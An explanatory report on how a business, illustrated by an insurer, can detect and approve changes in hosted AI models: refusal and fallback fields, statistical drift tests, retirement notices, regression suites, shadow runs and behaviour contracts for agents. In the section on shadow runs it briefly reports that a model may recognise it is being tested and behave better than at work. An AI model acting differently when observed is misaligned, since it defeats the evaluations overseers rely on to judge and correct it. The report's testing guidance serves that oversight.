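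For an insurer that handles medical claims, this could amount to a change of model. Suppose the filter had been sending 200 of every 1,000 medical questions to Opus. If the 85% reduction held for these questions, Opus would now answer 30 and Fable 5 would answer the other 170. Fable 5's answers may well be better, but the insurer would not have tested it on those questions. The remaining 30 answers would come from a newer version of Opus than before.

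### What the API returns

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out the current rules for Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, with the stop reason "refusal". The content may be empty. Software that checks only for error codes would count the request as a success. In a batch job, a refused item also has the result type "succeeded".

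The response usually names a policy area, such as cyber or bio, although this field can be empty too. Claude can refuse a handler's request even when the request itself isn't suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A forensic report attached to a cyber-insurance claim might trigger a classifier because it contains the attacker's code.

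A customer can accept a refusal, write its own retry, or ask the API to retry on another model. The API retry is in beta. With the setting "default", Anthropic picks the fallback model according to the category of the refusal, and it does not publish the routing for each model in advance. The customer can instead name up to three models from a permitted list, and the API tries them in order. Default routing needs less maintenance, but Anthropic may choose a model the customer has never approved, so an insurer with an approval gate should name its fallback models itself.

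Fallback covers only refusals by a safety classifier. If the requested model is overloaded, the API returns an overload error. If a classifier refuses the request and the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. Haiku 5.5 and batch jobs have no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers. The setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so an agent that starts other agents has to set it for each of them.

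After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided they include the fallback setting. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but a harmless follow-up about a burst pipe may go to the older model because of something earlier in the conversation. The API may also try the original model again at any time.

The customer can find out which model answered by reading several fields together.

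| Part of the response | What it shows | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| stop_reason | "refusal" if the classifier declined and no other model answered | The HTTP status still indicates success |
| model | The model that produced the returned message | In a streamed answer, the opening event names the original model if the refusal comes partway through |
| fallback block | Where one model's output ends and the next one's begins, and why | Absent when the API sends a follow-up straight to the fallback model |
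| usage.iterations | Every attempt, with its model; an entry called fallback_message marks the fallback | The entry also appears when the fallback model refuses, so the customer has to check the stop reason too |

The harness should store these fields with each draft decision. Anthropic advises customers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to raise an alert when the two counts diverge. A classifier can stop a response partway through, and Anthropic tells customers to discard partial output after a refusal. That output may contain a payment request, so the insurer's code should wait for the complete response before it pays anyone.

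None of these fields would have exposed the other problems. A misrouted request in August 2025 still went to Sonnet 4, but on the wrong kind of server, so the correct model name would not have changed. Claude Code called the right model but sent it too little of its earlier reasoning. Fable 5 still answered requests affected by its hidden safeguard. A customer has to examine the answers to notice changes like these.

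### How many probes it takes to meet a rare fault

A probe is a fixed request that the customer sends repeatedly to compare the answers with earlier ones. Suppose the insurer sends 100 probes while a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing error did at first. Each probe has a 99.2% chance of missing the fault, so if the probes are independent, the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.992^100, or about 45%. The insurer therefore has about a 55% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

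| Share of requests affected | Chance that 100 probes meet the fault | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Anthropic's API, worst hour) | Almost certain | 18 |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's API, early August) | 55% | 373 |
| 0.18% (Bedrock, peak) | 16% | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% (Vertex AI, upper limit) | 0.04% | About 750,000 |

A misrouted probe can still get a correct answer, so reaching a faulty server doesn't guarantee that the insurer will detect the fault. Suppose a healthy server fails 5% of the insurer's probes and a badly configured one fails 25%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.16%, too little to notice. Even in the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it rises only to 8.2%. A healthy system would produce eight or more failures in about 13% of runs of 100 probes, so a single run with that many failures would have been weak evidence of a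 fault.

Each probe should start a new conversation, because sticky routing may send every message in one conversation to the same server. But a single question could never have triggered the stale-session bug in Claude Code. To catch it, a probe would have had to start a task, pause for more than an hour and then continue for several turns.

Sending the same probes by more than one route also helps. If the answers get worse in a rented harness but not through the API, the harness is the likely cause. If they get worse on Anthropic's API but not on Bedrock, the customer should suspect the servers behind Anthropic's API. The insurer can reuse cases from its approval tests as probes, as long as it keeps the instructions and settings constant.

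### Statistical tests of an unchanged name

Counting right and wrong answers ignores most of what a response contains, so researchers have developed tests that compare the whole pattern of a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples, one from a trusted reference and one from the API under test. Because Claude is a closed model, the customer has no weights to use as a reference, but it can use answers it collected earlier from the same API.

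Their best test compares a sample of old answers with a sample of new answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the samples is the average count within the old sample plus the average within the new sample, minus twice the average between them. If old answers match one another at an average of 30 of 50 positions, new answers do the same, and old and new answers match at only 22, the distance is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about 30 and the distance close to zero. To judge whether 16 is more than chance, the tester can pool the two samples, split them at random many times and see how often the distance is at least as large.

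With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a change) of 77.4% across the changes that Gao and colleagues tried, which included compressing the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. It could also detect fine-tuning on code from prompts to continue Wikipedia articles. In the summer of 2024, the team applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost of auditing many endpoints every hour would add up.

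*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to monitor a hosted model. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return and records the log probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens. These values vary even when the model is unchanged, because the provider processes requests in varying batches and on different machines, so the test compares averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost about 14 US cents a year, compared with 146 dollars for Model Equality Testing.

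The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 readings with the next 24 and set a high threshold for raising an alarm. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were on open-weight models. Two of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The providers have not confirmed the suspected changes, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software.

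The study found no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the dated GPT-4o version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which it tracked from June to December 2025. This is fairly good evidence that pinning worked there. However, the method has limited use because only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the OpenRouter gateway returned the probabilities it needs.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Their method needs only the model's answer, and it uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. With such prompts, a small change to the model can visibly shift how often each token appears if the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, is low. The model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the score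 divided by the temperature. Suppose two tokens both score 5.00, and a small change to the model lowers one of them to 4.98. At temperature 1 the split moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5, which is too small a shift to detect in a small sample. At temperature 0.01 it moves to about 88–12. If one token had already been a full point ahead, the same change would have had no visible effect.

These near-ties are common. The researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. On most commercial APIs, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find suitable prompts. They tested the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. It cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of the answers. A customer could run it on a closed model if the API allows a low temperature setting.

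Much of the other research deals with dishonest sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. It reports that answers sold by one such service as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a seller, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates this kind of substitution from drift, in which the provider considers the model unchanged but its configuration differs from the one the customer tested. Anthropic's serving faults were closer to drift than to substitution.

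Providers can also set off a false alarm by serving the same model in different legitimate ways, such as on different hardware. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a test that allows for this variation. It kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest endpoints they checked, and it detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. The test needed a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing on the auditor's own hardware.

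Even that share is much larger than the 0.8% of early August 2025. A fault at the 0.8% rate would affect two or three of 300 test requests. The hourly method of Chauvin and colleagues would have encountered it on only about one day in six, and a single odd reading among 24 hardly changes an average. Tests of this kind are good at detecting a lasting change that affects every request, such as new weights or a new system prompt, but poor at detecting a rare fault on a few servers.

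Rare faults are easier to detect in the insurer's own traffic than in daily test probes, because the traffic is a larger sample. If the insurer sends 5,000 requests a day, a 0.8% fault affects about 40 of them, but would appear less than once on average in 100 daily probes. A simple check on every draft could have held back English text containing Thai characters. Such a check can't detect a fluent draft that wrongly refuses a claim, so the insurer also needs to count how often handlers overturn the assistant's drafts, by day, cloud platform and the model that answered.

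## Retired model versions: testing and approving a replacement

A customer can pin a version and monitor it, but the provider eventually switches that version off. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November, 61 days later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the recommended replacement. Requests for the retired model now fail with a 404 ("not found") error.

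Suppose the insurer's claims assistant had used Sonnet 4.5 since autumn 2025. Pinning the version would have protected the assistant from untested weights for about a year before the retirement notice arrived, and the insurer would then have had two months to test and approve a successor. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but an insurer can't count on regaining access.

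### Notice periods and shutdown dates

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In 2025 it gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but so far in 2026 it has given between 60 and 62 days each time. It emails customers who use the model on its own API. Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they operate, so customers who buy Claude through a cloud company have to check which dates apply to them.

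OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and three for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave notice for GPT-5 on 11 June 2026, six months before its shutdown date of 11 December. But it does not always seem to follow the policy, since on 14 October it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and two dated versions of GPT-4o.

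The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In June, customers in the forum thread *Clarification needed* quoted a shutdown schedule that named GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By November the schedule named GPT-6.1 Sol, which endoflife.date lists as released on 29 September. A customer who wanted to move to the model OpenAI now recommends therefore had just over ten weeks to test it before the shutdown.

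Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry service and sets its own retirement dates. Under its June 2026 schedule, GPT-5 was due to run until 6 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's shutdown. Models on Foundry normally last 18 months from launch, and Microsoft grants no extensions. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, in case a better one appears before then.

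| Provider | Minimum notice | Example from 2026 | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice 30 September, retirement 30 November | Requests fail with error 404 |
| OpenAI | Six months, three months or about two weeks, depending on the type of model | GPT-5: notice 11 June, shutdown 11 December | The model stops accepting requests. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep it. |
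| Microsoft | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Two versions of GPT-4o: retirement from Standard deployments on 31 March | Automatic upgrade, here to GPT-5.1, or error 410 if the customer has opted out |

### Aliases and automatic upgrades

Using a model name without a date does not avoid the shutdown. Anthropic retired claude-sonnet-4-5 together with the dated ID, and OpenAI gives gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07 the same shutdown date. The customer who started the forum thread asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated version shut down, and it will not. An alias such as chat-latest does keep working, but only because requests are sent to a different model, which the customer has not tested.

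Customers on Microsoft's Standard service can set a deployment (their own named connection to a model) to upgrade when Microsoft sets a new default version, to upgrade when the current version retires, or never to upgrade. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working when its version retires. Customers who have reserved capacity always have to migrate their deployments themselves.

An automatic upgrade can also bring in a model that the customer had no chance to test under the same conditions. GPT-5.1 was not available on the Standard service until March, when Microsoft introduced it in eight regions by upgrading the two GPT-4o versions. Before then, customers in those regions could have tested it only on another type of deployment.

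*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends upgrading high-risk or regulated applications manually, important ones automatically when their model version retires, and the rest automatically whenever the default version changes. The insurer should treat its assistant as high-risk. If it missed the retirement date with automatic upgrades on, an untested model would start drafting decisions and paying claims. With them off, the assistant would stop and staff would handle the claims, which is slower but safer.

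Software can check for these dates. OpenAI's list of models includes any shutdown dates OpenAI has set, and Microsoft's API also provides retirement dates. The insurer's engineers would need to be careful with the API's status field, where "Deprecated" means that the model has already stopped working, whereas in Microsoft's documentation a deprecated model still works for existing customers.

### Finding every use of the old model

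Approving a replacement starts with an inventory of the applications that use the retiring model. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by API key and model to see where software still calls the retiring version. For each application, Nagvekar would record its importance, owner, region, model version, API version, upgrade policy and fallback deployment.

The insurer should also check for less obvious uses of Sonnet 4.5. It might be a fallback model for another application, or the judge that scores the evaluation suite. If it is the judge, its retirement would change both the judge and the model being evaluated at the same time.

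A new model may also reject the old settings. If the insurer had set the temperature to zero to make drafts more consistent, its requests would fail on Sonnet 5.5, because Anthropic no longer accepts a customised temperature on recent models. Nagvekar considers changing the model and the API together the riskiest kind of migration. The insurer could reduce that risk by removing the setting from its requests to Sonnet 4.5 and measuring the effect before changing the model.

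Instructions that suited the old model may also need rewriting. Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles* advises customers to test the model, instructions, settings and retrieval as one combination and to keep that combination together in production. The insurer therefore tests and approves all four as a single release.

### Drawing test cases from real work

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite built from core workflows and past failures. The customer reruns it whenever the model, the instructions or the ranking of retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents.

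A random sample of 400 closed claims would contain too few difficult ones. If 1% of claims depend on a disputed exclusion, the sample would include about four. The insurer might instead take 200 claims at random, 120 from rare or expensive categories, and 80 that its staff or the assistant once got wrong. Only the random 200 would give a fair estimate of performance on everyday work, because the other 200 overrepresent hard cases.

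For each claim, the insurer needs to store the file as it stood on the day of the decision and the policy wording then in force. The original decision may have been wrong, so two handlers should decide each case again independently. If they still disagree after discussing it, the insurer should accept both answers or drop the case.

Code can check most of what matters: whether the draft grants or refuses the claim, the amount, whether the cited clause exists in that policy, and whether the output has the right format. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that respond to faults in industrial plants. On every update, operators replay recorded faults and use a separate validator's verdict to decide whether to accept the new version, however closely its text resembles the old one's. Two letters can share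 nearly every word even when one grants a claim and the other refuses it. The tutorial also recommends testing the output format strictly, because a broken format is more likely than worse reasoning and easier to detect.

The insurer should report scores by type of risk as well as in total. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) compared several model versions and found that targeted tests in particular risk areas could reveal regressions that overall scores missed. Chishti describes this validation as exploratory, and it is still unclear how to set reliable pass marks for a system whose answers vary.

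A model that has seen the test answers in training can score well from memory. Closed claims are less likely than public benchmarks to have been in the training data, provided that the insurer never publishes them, uses terms under which the provider doesn't train on its inputs, and leaves them out of its own fine-tuning data. The insurer's engineers can also spoil the test if they keep rewriting the instructions until all 400 cases pass, because the instructions will then be fitted to those cases. They need a separate set of cases for revising the instructions.

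Even a well-protected suite becomes outdated as policy wordings change and new kinds of claim appear. The insurer can keep a fixed core of cases for comparison over time, add cases every month from drafts that handlers overturned, and drop those whose policy wording no longer applies. Whenever the suite changes, both model versions have to run on the same edition. These updates help the suite catch known failures, but it will still miss unfamiliar ones, so approval also needs other checks.

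### The side-by-side run: 372 against 376

In the side-by-side run, both versions receive the same 400 files with the same retrieved passages. The insurer has to complete the run before the shutdown date and save the old version's answers, because that version won't be available afterwards. Suppose the old version passes 372 cases and the new one passes 376.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
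|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 358 | 14 | 372 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 376 | 24 | 400 |

The score rose from 93% to 94%, but the result changed in 32 cases, or 8% of the suite. The average doesn't show the 14 regressions because the 18 improvements outnumber them.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those 32 cases. If neither version were better overall, each change would be as likely to be an improvement as a regression. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which here is (14 − 18)² / (14 + 18) = 0.5. It must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. An exact calculation shows that, if neither version were better overall, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 18 would occur about 60% of the time. The insurer therefore has no good evidence that the new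 version is better or worse overall, whereas a split of 23 to 9 would have been convincing.

McNemar's test, like the average, treats every case as equally important, so someone has to read the 14 regressions. Eleven might be drafts with the right decision and the wrong clause number, while the other three refuse burst-pipe claims that the policy covers. A better draft for one policyholder doesn't make up for wrongly refusing another, so those three should block approval even though the score went up. The insurer should write down which errors block a release before it sees any results, because a team facing a shutdown date will be tempted to excuse the errors it finds.

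The company can still approve a blocked model later. If the new version misreads one exclusion in all three cases, the engineers can clarify the instruction or send such claims to staff. They then have to rerun the whole suite, since a fix for one kind of claim can cause errors in another.

Some of the 32 changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The insurer can estimate how many by running the old version twice and counting the cases where the two results differ. Repeating each case also shows which ones a version gets right only some of the time. If a version handles a claim correctly 95% of the time and the runs are independent, it has a 95% chance of passing a single run but only about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of passing eight in a row.

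Scoring errors can create false changes as well. Code can't judge whether a refusal letter is clear and courteous, so many companies use another model as the judge. Suppose this judge gives a wrong verdict on 5% of drafts, independently for each version. If both versions wrote equally good letters in 400 cases, the judge would still get exactly one of the two verdicts wrong in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of them. That would add 38 apparent changes, more than the 32 in the table. The insurer can limit these false changes by using the judge only for style, comparing its verdicts with handlers' verdicts on a sample, and having a person read every regression it reports. It also has to use the same version of the judge for both versions of the model.

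### How much a clean run can show

Suppose the insurer now tests the new version on 300 claims for one serious error, such as paying more than the policy allows, and finds none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the insurer can rule out only error rates above about 1%. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year could still overpay on 100 of them. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the insurer would need to test about 3,000 claims and find no errors.

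This calculation also assumes that the test claims resemble future claims. Few companies have 3,000 checked cases to test for a single type of error, so for an error this serious the insurer needs a limit in the payment service as well as a test.

### Regressions that researchers have measured

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, medical licence questions and code. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. The researchers attributed part of GPT-4's drop to the model becoming less responsive to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 also became worse at following users' instructions in general, which could affect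 any application built on carefully worded prompts.

*ReCatcher* (2025) is a regression-testing method for models that write code. Its experiments cover fine-tuning a model, merging it with another, and replacing it with a new release from the same family. To separate the effects of fine-tuning and merging, the experiments use variants of CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that had been either fine-tuned or merged, but not both.

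*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers five updates within model families, plus the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. Average accuracy could rise while individual answers went from right to wrong. No single signal was best at identifying those answers without an answer key across all tasks. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned worked best for harder mathematics and code. The insurer therefore needs cases with known answers and can't rely on reviewing only the drafts the new version seems unsure about.

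Models used as judges regress too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six model families on deciding whether a document is relevant to a search query. It calls the common assumption that a newer model is a "drop-in" replacement "fundamentally flawed". For nearly all the families, one of the two prompt wordings tested produced much higher regression rates than the other.

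The same study found that rolling back a successful upgrade can cause more regressions than the upgrade did. For the insurer, moving to the new version breaks 14 cases, but returning to the old one would break the 18 that the new version fixed.

Changes to document search cause the same problem. *RAGFlip* (2026) compares BM25, a long-established keyword search method, with newer search models. It counts the questions for which BM25 found a relevant passage in its top ten results and the newer model did not. With one of these models, BGE, this happened for 143 of 6,484 questions in the HotpotQA collection, or about 2%. In 119 of the 143, the model that writes the answers had already been wrong with BM25's passages. The other 24 answers all went from right to wrong. Across BGE and two other search models, losing the passage turned 76 of 79 correct answers into wrong ones. If the insurer plans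 to replace both its document search and its model, it should test each change separately before testing them together.

### Shadow run, canary release and sign-off

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would at work. OpenAI has discussed this problem in relation to its own evaluations. The insurer can make recognition less likely by sending test claims through its normal harness, with the usual instructions, scanned letters and spelling mistakes. It can avoid the problem almost entirely with a shadow run, in which the harness also sends each live claim request to the new version and stores the draft answer, while handlers see only the old version's work.

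The shadow version must not pay anyone. When it requests a payment, the harness should record the request and return a simulated result. After that, the two versions may have different information, so the insurer should compare their first payment requests as well as their final answers. The run also provides real figures for speed, cost and refusals by the provider's safety filters, although the insurer pays for two models while it lasts.

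If the insurer handles 5,000 requests a day and the two versions give different answers to 8% of them, it will have 400 pairs of answers a day to examine. Handlers could review every pair in which one answer is to pay and the other is to refuse, and a random sample of the rest.

In the canary release that follows, the new version answers a small share of real requests. A 2% share would be 100 requests a day, or 300 over three days. A fault that affects 1% of requests would then be likely to appear at least once, though a handler would still have to notice it. The harness should assign requests by claim number so that a claimant doesn't get contradictory answers from two versions. During this stage, every payment the new version requests should require staff approval. The insurer can compare how often handlers overturn the new version's drafts with how often they overturn the old version's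 over the same days.

If Sonnet 4.5 retires on 30 November, the canary release has to finish well before then. If the insurer discovered a serious fault on 1 December, it could not return to Sonnet 4.5 and would need another tested model to take over. This is why Nagvekar wants every application to have one.

The named approver accepts or refuses the release as a whole. The record should include the version of the test suite, the results by risk category, a decision on each of the 14 regressions, the findings from live traffic and the earliest date the new model could be retired. Anthropic lists the retirement date for Sonnet 5.5 as no earlier than 28 September 2027.

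*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. When a provider releases a new model version, the customer must suspend the affected agent until it passes a new validation gate, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. Suspension seems unnecessary if the insurer has pinned its version and can keep using it during the tests, but it makes more sense if the model has changed without warning. The proposal also requires customers to rebuild the baseline they use to monitor the agent, because comparing the new model with the old one's behaviour may raise false alarms or miss real problems.

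### Enforcing a list of approved models

An approval has little effect if engineers can still call any model they like. On Azure, administrators can set a policy that lists the publishers and exact model versions the company allows. Azure blocks the deployment of anything else if the policy is set to "Deny", but not if it is set to "Audit". Microsoft advises administrators to wait at least 15 minutes after assigning the policy and then test it by trying to deploy a model that isn't on the list.

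According to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*, a company can let staff use a model but not tune it. If a company-wide policy denies a model and a project's policy allows it, the denial normally applies unless someone sets the project's policy to override the policies above it. The insurer therefore has to restrict who can change that setting.

Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, initially gives every user access to all the models it hosts. To restrict access, an administrator removes the general permission and then grants access to approved models one at a time, according to Databricks' *Foundation model Unity Catalog permissions*. Pay-per-token calls to other models stop immediately, but endpoints with reserved capacity continue serving a forbidden model until someone deletes them. Similarly, Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy*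 says that a new rule flags existing model router deployments that break it, but an administrator has to correct or delete them. Whichever platform it uses, the insurer needs to check what was already running when it introduced its list of approved models.

If the insurer calls a provider's API directly, it can build the same control into a gateway, a server that all model requests pass through. The gateway holds the only API key and rejects any request for a model that isn't on the list. It can also check the model name in each response, which would reveal an unapproved fallback.

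### When a router changes its pool of models

Microsoft's model router complicates such lists because it chooses a model for each request. The customer deploys the router under a single name and version, but the models it chooses from can change. In December 2025 Microsoft described version 2025-11-18 as having a fixed set of 18 models. By June 2026 the set had grown to 28, and Microsoft said that it added models to this version without changing its identifier. Microsoft's *model-router* catalogue page now lists GPT-6.1 Sol under the same version, although OpenAI released that model ten months after the version's date.

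InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes an August change that added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models. Customers with the default configuration received the new pool without redeploying anything. Customers who had selected a subset of models did not get the new ones, which the router leaves out until the customer includes them. Claude models also need a separate deployment before the router can use them.

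Microsoft presented the automatic update as a convenience because the customer's software keeps working, but Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." A new model may return its answer in the same format and still refuse different claims. The router can reliably accept only as much text as fits in the smallest context window in its pool, so adding a model with a smaller window could cause long claim files to fail that had worked the day before.

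If the insurer uses the router, it should select a subset of at least two models and put each through the gate. The router stays within that subset when a model fails, so a single model would leave it no fallback. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, which the insurer can log as it does for fallbacks. In *Don't Build Around Today's Model. Build for the AI Control Plane*, Wiggers (2026) generally favours letting models change behind a stable connection. However, he prefers a pinned version for regulated decisions that need reproducible behaviour, because a silent change to the pool invalidates earlier evaluations until the customer reruns them.

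## Agent Behavioral Contracts: rules for behaviour that software can check

The approval tests cover 400 old claims, but the live assistant will receive claims unlike any of them. With a behaviour contract, software also checks each reply and action as it happens.

The idea comes from design by contract, a programming method that Bertrand Meyer described in 1992. Programmers write down what must be true before a piece of software runs (preconditions), what it guarantees afterwards (postconditions) and what must stay true throughout (invariants). A function that pays claims might require an open claim and a positive amount, guarantee that the claim's remaining balance falls by that amount, and never let the balance drop below zero. If a precondition fails, the fault is in the code that called the function, whereas a failed postcondition is the fault of the function itself.

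Meyer's method assumes that the same input always produces the same output. Language models break that assumption, so a contract for an agent also has to state how often it must hold.

### The parts of an agent's contract

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the method to agents. Its contracts have preconditions on the starting state, invariants that the state of the work must meet at every step (such as no personal data in the output), governance rules on actions (such as spending limits and forbidden tools), and recovery steps.

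Each invariant or governance rule is either hard or soft. A single breach of a hard rule breaks the contract. An agent may break a soft rule, such as one about tone, if it complies again within a set number of steps. Only soft rules have recovery actions, and a person or another program takes over when no automatic action is available.

The contract's author writes the rules in YAML, a plain-text format for structured settings. A rule might require the field "output.tone_score" to be at least 0.7. The contract software compares the number with 0.7, but another program, such as a tone classifier, has to produce the number, so the rule is only as accurate as that program. Bhardwaj at first withheld parts of the system because of a patent application. The library can now be downloaded from PyPI as *agentassert-abc* and has 14 operators for writing such comparisons.

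### How often the agent has to comply

Bhardwaj defines compliance with three numbers, p, δ and k. The probability that the agent breaks no hard rules in a whole session must be at least p. The share of soft rules it satisfies may fall below 1 − δ, but the probability that it returns to that level within k steps every time must also be at least p.

Suppose the insurer has ten soft rules and sets p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 2. The assistant may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two at step 4, it has to satisfy at least nine again by step 6. At least 95% of sessions must meet this standard, and at least 95% must have no hard breach.

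The argument for allowing recovery is that even rare breaches add up over many steps. An agent with a 99% chance of complying at each step, independent of the others, has a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a breach (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it repairs 95% of its breaches in time, the expected number of unrepaired breaches is 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the chance of having none is at least 95%.

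The 95%, however, is the chance that the agent repairs every breach, while the chance that it never commits one is still 36.6%. Rewriting a rude letter before anyone sends it solves the problem, but a better second answer does not recover a wrong payment. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without a breach, the agent would need a 99.99% chance of complying at each step.

The three symbols are also easy to misread. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose results vary, cites the same definition but uses k for a number of consecutive observations and δ for a ceiling on drift. It accepts a test run as evidence of compliance when the lower end of the confidence interval for the pass rate is at least p. An insurer that uses such a standard should define each number in words.

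### Drift, and what the theorem assumes

Bhardwaj also scores how far an agent has drifted from its intended behaviour. The drift score combines the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking with a measure of how much its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix, taken from sessions in which it complied. That measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no actions in common.

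Suppose 80% of the assistant's actions used to be drafts and 20% payment requests, and the split is now 60% and 40%. The divergence is about 0.035. If the assistant is also breaking one of 12 equally weighted rules, the gap in compliance is 1/12, or 0.083. With the default weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the drift score is 0.6 × 0.083 + 0.4 × 0.035, or about 0.064.

The paper's main theorem models this score with the equation dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW, which physicists use for a particle pushed by random noise and pulled back by a spring. Here D is drift, α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of correction, and σdW is random noise. Drift settles at an average of α/γ, where correction offsets the agent's own drift. If the agent gains 0.02 per turn and correction removes 20% of the current drift per turn, the average is 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. The theorem also gives an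 upper limit on how often drift rises far above that average.

The mathematics is standard, and the result holds if agents follow the equation. That requires constant rates of drift and correction, a correction proportional to the drift, and noise of a particular kind. The simple limit on high drift also requires a session long enough for the score to settle, and Bhardwaj concedes that six-turn sessions may be too short.

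The evidence that agents behave this way is weak. If drift starts low and follows the equation, it should on average rise fastest at the beginning and then level off. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last. Bhardwaj reads the results as confirming the theorem because drift stayed below the alert threshold, but agents without a contract had no drift score to compare it with.

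### What the experiments measured

The main experiment used seven models from six companies, ten financial-advice tasks and six-turn conversations. Each model completed 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without. In the sessions with a contract, the system prompt listed the rules, software monitored each turn, and the model got one chance to rewrite an answer that broke a soft rule. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, judged every answer against 12 rules.

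Agents with a contract broke soft rules an average of 6.15 times per session, compared with 0.10 times for agents without one. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect and compares it to a new test suite, which reveals bugs without causing them. But the same evaluator checked both groups' transcripts, so greater visibility can't explain the difference. Either the contract changed how the agents answered, or the evaluator did not treat the two groups alike. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 breaches in six turns and varied little between sessions, which would fit a single rule failing in nearly every answer.

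Compliance with hard rules averaged 97.3% with a contract and 96.1% without one. The improvement was statistically significant for only two models, Mistral Large 3 (from 83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 91.4% to 94.6%). The software logged breaches of hard rules but did not repair them, so the gain may have come from putting the rules in the prompt.

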